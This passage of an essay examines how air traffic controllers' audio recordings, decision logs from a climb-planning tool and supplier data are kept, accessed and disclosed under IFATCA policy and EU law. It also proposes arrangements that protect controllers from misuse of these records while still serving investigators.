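Controllers' fears about records are clearest in the argument over microphones. In its 2026 conference paper, IFATCA describes what microphones would pick up in a quiet hour. Controllers chat about their interests, which helps them stay alert and work as a team, and they let off steam about colleagues and managers. A remark taken out of context could sound much worse than it was. Controllers mainly fear that a manager will extract such talk solely to discipline someone. They also object to long storage, since each extra day adds conversations that no investigation needs.

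The paper proposed these conditions for the federation's policy:

- Recording captures sound only, never pictures.
- Only incident and accident investigations may use it.
- Controllers' representatives and the authorities agree on a maximum storage period, with ICAO's minimum as a guide.
- The same parties agree on who has access.
- Before anyone installs the equipment, the law bans use of the recordings against a controller in criminal or civil cases, with substantial penalties.

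These are less strict than the federation's earlier demands. IFATCA's *Use of Area Voice Recordings in the ATC Environment* (2008) accepted such recordings only for accidents, allowed the provider no access, and called for controllers to be able to erase them if no accident had occurred. The 2026 draft also drops existing policy's requirement that an independent authority within the provider manage the system, and requires only that people approved by both sides manage it. That seems a mistake, because those people may still report to a manager whom controllers fear.

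The best reply to the objections is in IFATCA's own paper, which concedes that spoken coordination between neighbouring controllers can leave gaps in the evidence. If a controller approves a descent that a colleague asked for across the desk, and it causes a loss of separation, the recording is the controller's best evidence that the idea was not their own. It would also lead investigators to the traffic in the next sector that prompted the request.

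Investigators need a few minutes of sound around an event, however, and this is no argument for letting anyone listen on other days.

### A log of every proposal

A decision record is less intrusive than a microphone in that it doesn't capture private conversation, but it is a stricter form of surveillance of the work itself. A manager could sort a year of decision records in seconds, whereas nobody can listen to a year of audio. A controller who works 1,000 hours at a position and makes 40 recorded decisions an hour would generate 40,000 timed entries, each showing whether they accepted, changed or rejected a proposal and how long they took.

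European law protects ambient audio more strongly than the searchable log, even though the log could be used to rank every controller in the building. The protection is suited to recordings that invade private life and neglects the risks of measuring performance. A provider that introduces such a log should therefore agree in advance not to use it for discipline or individual assessment, unless an investigation finds signs of gross negligence.

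Removing names from a decision log would not be enough to hide who made each decision. Regulation 376/2014, as the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes it, distinguishes "disidentified" reports, which have lost personal data such as names, from anonymised ones, which have also lost any detail from which someone could infer the person. A log without staff numbers is only disidentified, since anyone with the duty roster can see who was working the sector at 14:07. For routine studies, the provider can release monthly totals for a whole unit instead of individual records. A study of how often the climb predictor is wrong needs the aircraft type, the prediction and the actual climb, but nothing about the controller.

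Investigators can't work from totals alone. To explain why nobody stopped flight 905, they need to know what one controller saw and did in particular minutes. This justifies collecting the detail, but not letting managers search it.

### The supplier's secrets

The planner's supplier has its own reasons to resist disclosure, since a climb model may have taken years to develop and a copy could leak. ICAO treats industry's proprietary information as sensitive because releasing it can cause undue financial damage.

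The European Union's regulation gives investigators free access to the records of aircraft manufacturers, airlines and service providers, but does not name suppliers of air traffic software. Investigators could summon a supplier's engineers as witnesses and require them to produce evidence, though this power is easier to dispute than a right of free access. A service provider can't use a confidentiality clause to withhold records, but it can hand over only the records it has. Contracts should therefore secure access to the supplier's records before the software goes into use.

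Investigators often don't need the model's source code, because they can replay a proposal with the archived version. They could do this in a secure room at the supplier's office, as long as they choose the inputs and confirm the version themselves. If they found that the model is poor for all heavy aircraft, they would also need to examine its training data. An independent expert bound to secrecy should do that work, because the supplier has too much at stake to be the only one interpreting the data.

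The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will give civil courts stronger powers to obtain evidence about software. It counts software as a product, and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An injured person who presents a plausible claim can ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can act to keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form, which could be very important for a neural network. If the supplier does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the software was defective unless the supplier proves otherwise.

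The directive partly removes the apparent advantage of keeping no logs, which is that the supplier then has nothing to disclose. A court must presume a defect, or its causal link to the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

The directive will still apply to few air traffic events. It compensates people for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, so nobody can claim for a loss of separation that hurts no one. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that software already on the market stays under the 1985 rules and that Ireland had published no draft law by 4 December. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has only proposed treating software as a product, and the proposal is open for comment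 until 14 January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

Germany has gone further by letting its courts order disclosure from third parties, such as a software supplier whom nobody has sued, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. But a third party may refuse to reveal trade secrets, and its refusal does not create a presumption of defect. A passenger who sued only the manufacturer of the displays might therefore learn little about the planner that fed them.

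These rules could also expose controllers. If the supplier's log contains each proposal and the time of the controller's click, a claimant may get it through the product directive without asking the provider for its protected copy. It is unclear whether the aviation regulation would protect the supplier's copy as a recording "from" a control unit. The safest course is to send the supplier no staff numbers or position names.

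### Four ways to control access

| Arrangement | What it protects | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators and courts use separate copies | The independence of the safety investigation | Little protection for controllers if both copies hold the same entries |
| An independent custodian holds the record | Controllers from casual searches, and the record from a provider with something to hide | Engineers' quick access when software fails |
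| Nobody opens the record until a defined event occurs | Ordinary days, which are nearly all of them | Slow faults that cause no event |
| The system logs every viewing | Nothing in advance, but misuse becomes detectable | Some privacy for investigators, whose searches show their suspicions |

ICAO's advice on copies amounts to the first arrangement. A provider could make it more protective by giving courts a less detailed copy, such as one that shows who approved a clearance but not how long they took. But the missing detail might be a careful controller's best defence. Controllers could have the right to release the full entry, but a court might then hold a refusal against them.

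The events that allow managers to read the record need to be defined carefully. If every conflict alert counted, managers in a tower with as many alerts as Washington's could read nearly everything. A better list would be a loss of separation, a report from a pilot or controller, and an unexplained software failure. Monthly totals without names would cover faults that develop slowly.

An access log takes little effort to keep and should accompany any of the other arrangements, but it deters misuse only if someone outside management reads it. Controllers' representatives are the obvious choice. They should see investigators' searches only after the final report, so that nobody can use the log to follow the inquiry as it develops.

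A sensible combination would be for the provider to keep the entries, with codes in place of staff numbers, and for a custodian outside its management to hold the list linking codes to people. Engineers could then study a software failure within minutes, but anyone who wanted a name would have to show the custodian that a listed event had occurred. The duty roster would need the same protection, because a manager could otherwise work out the names from it.

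None of this binds a judge, but the EU regulation lets member states limit the cases in which a court may order disclosure. Controllers who want a firmer guarantee than their employer's promise therefore have to seek it from their parliaments.
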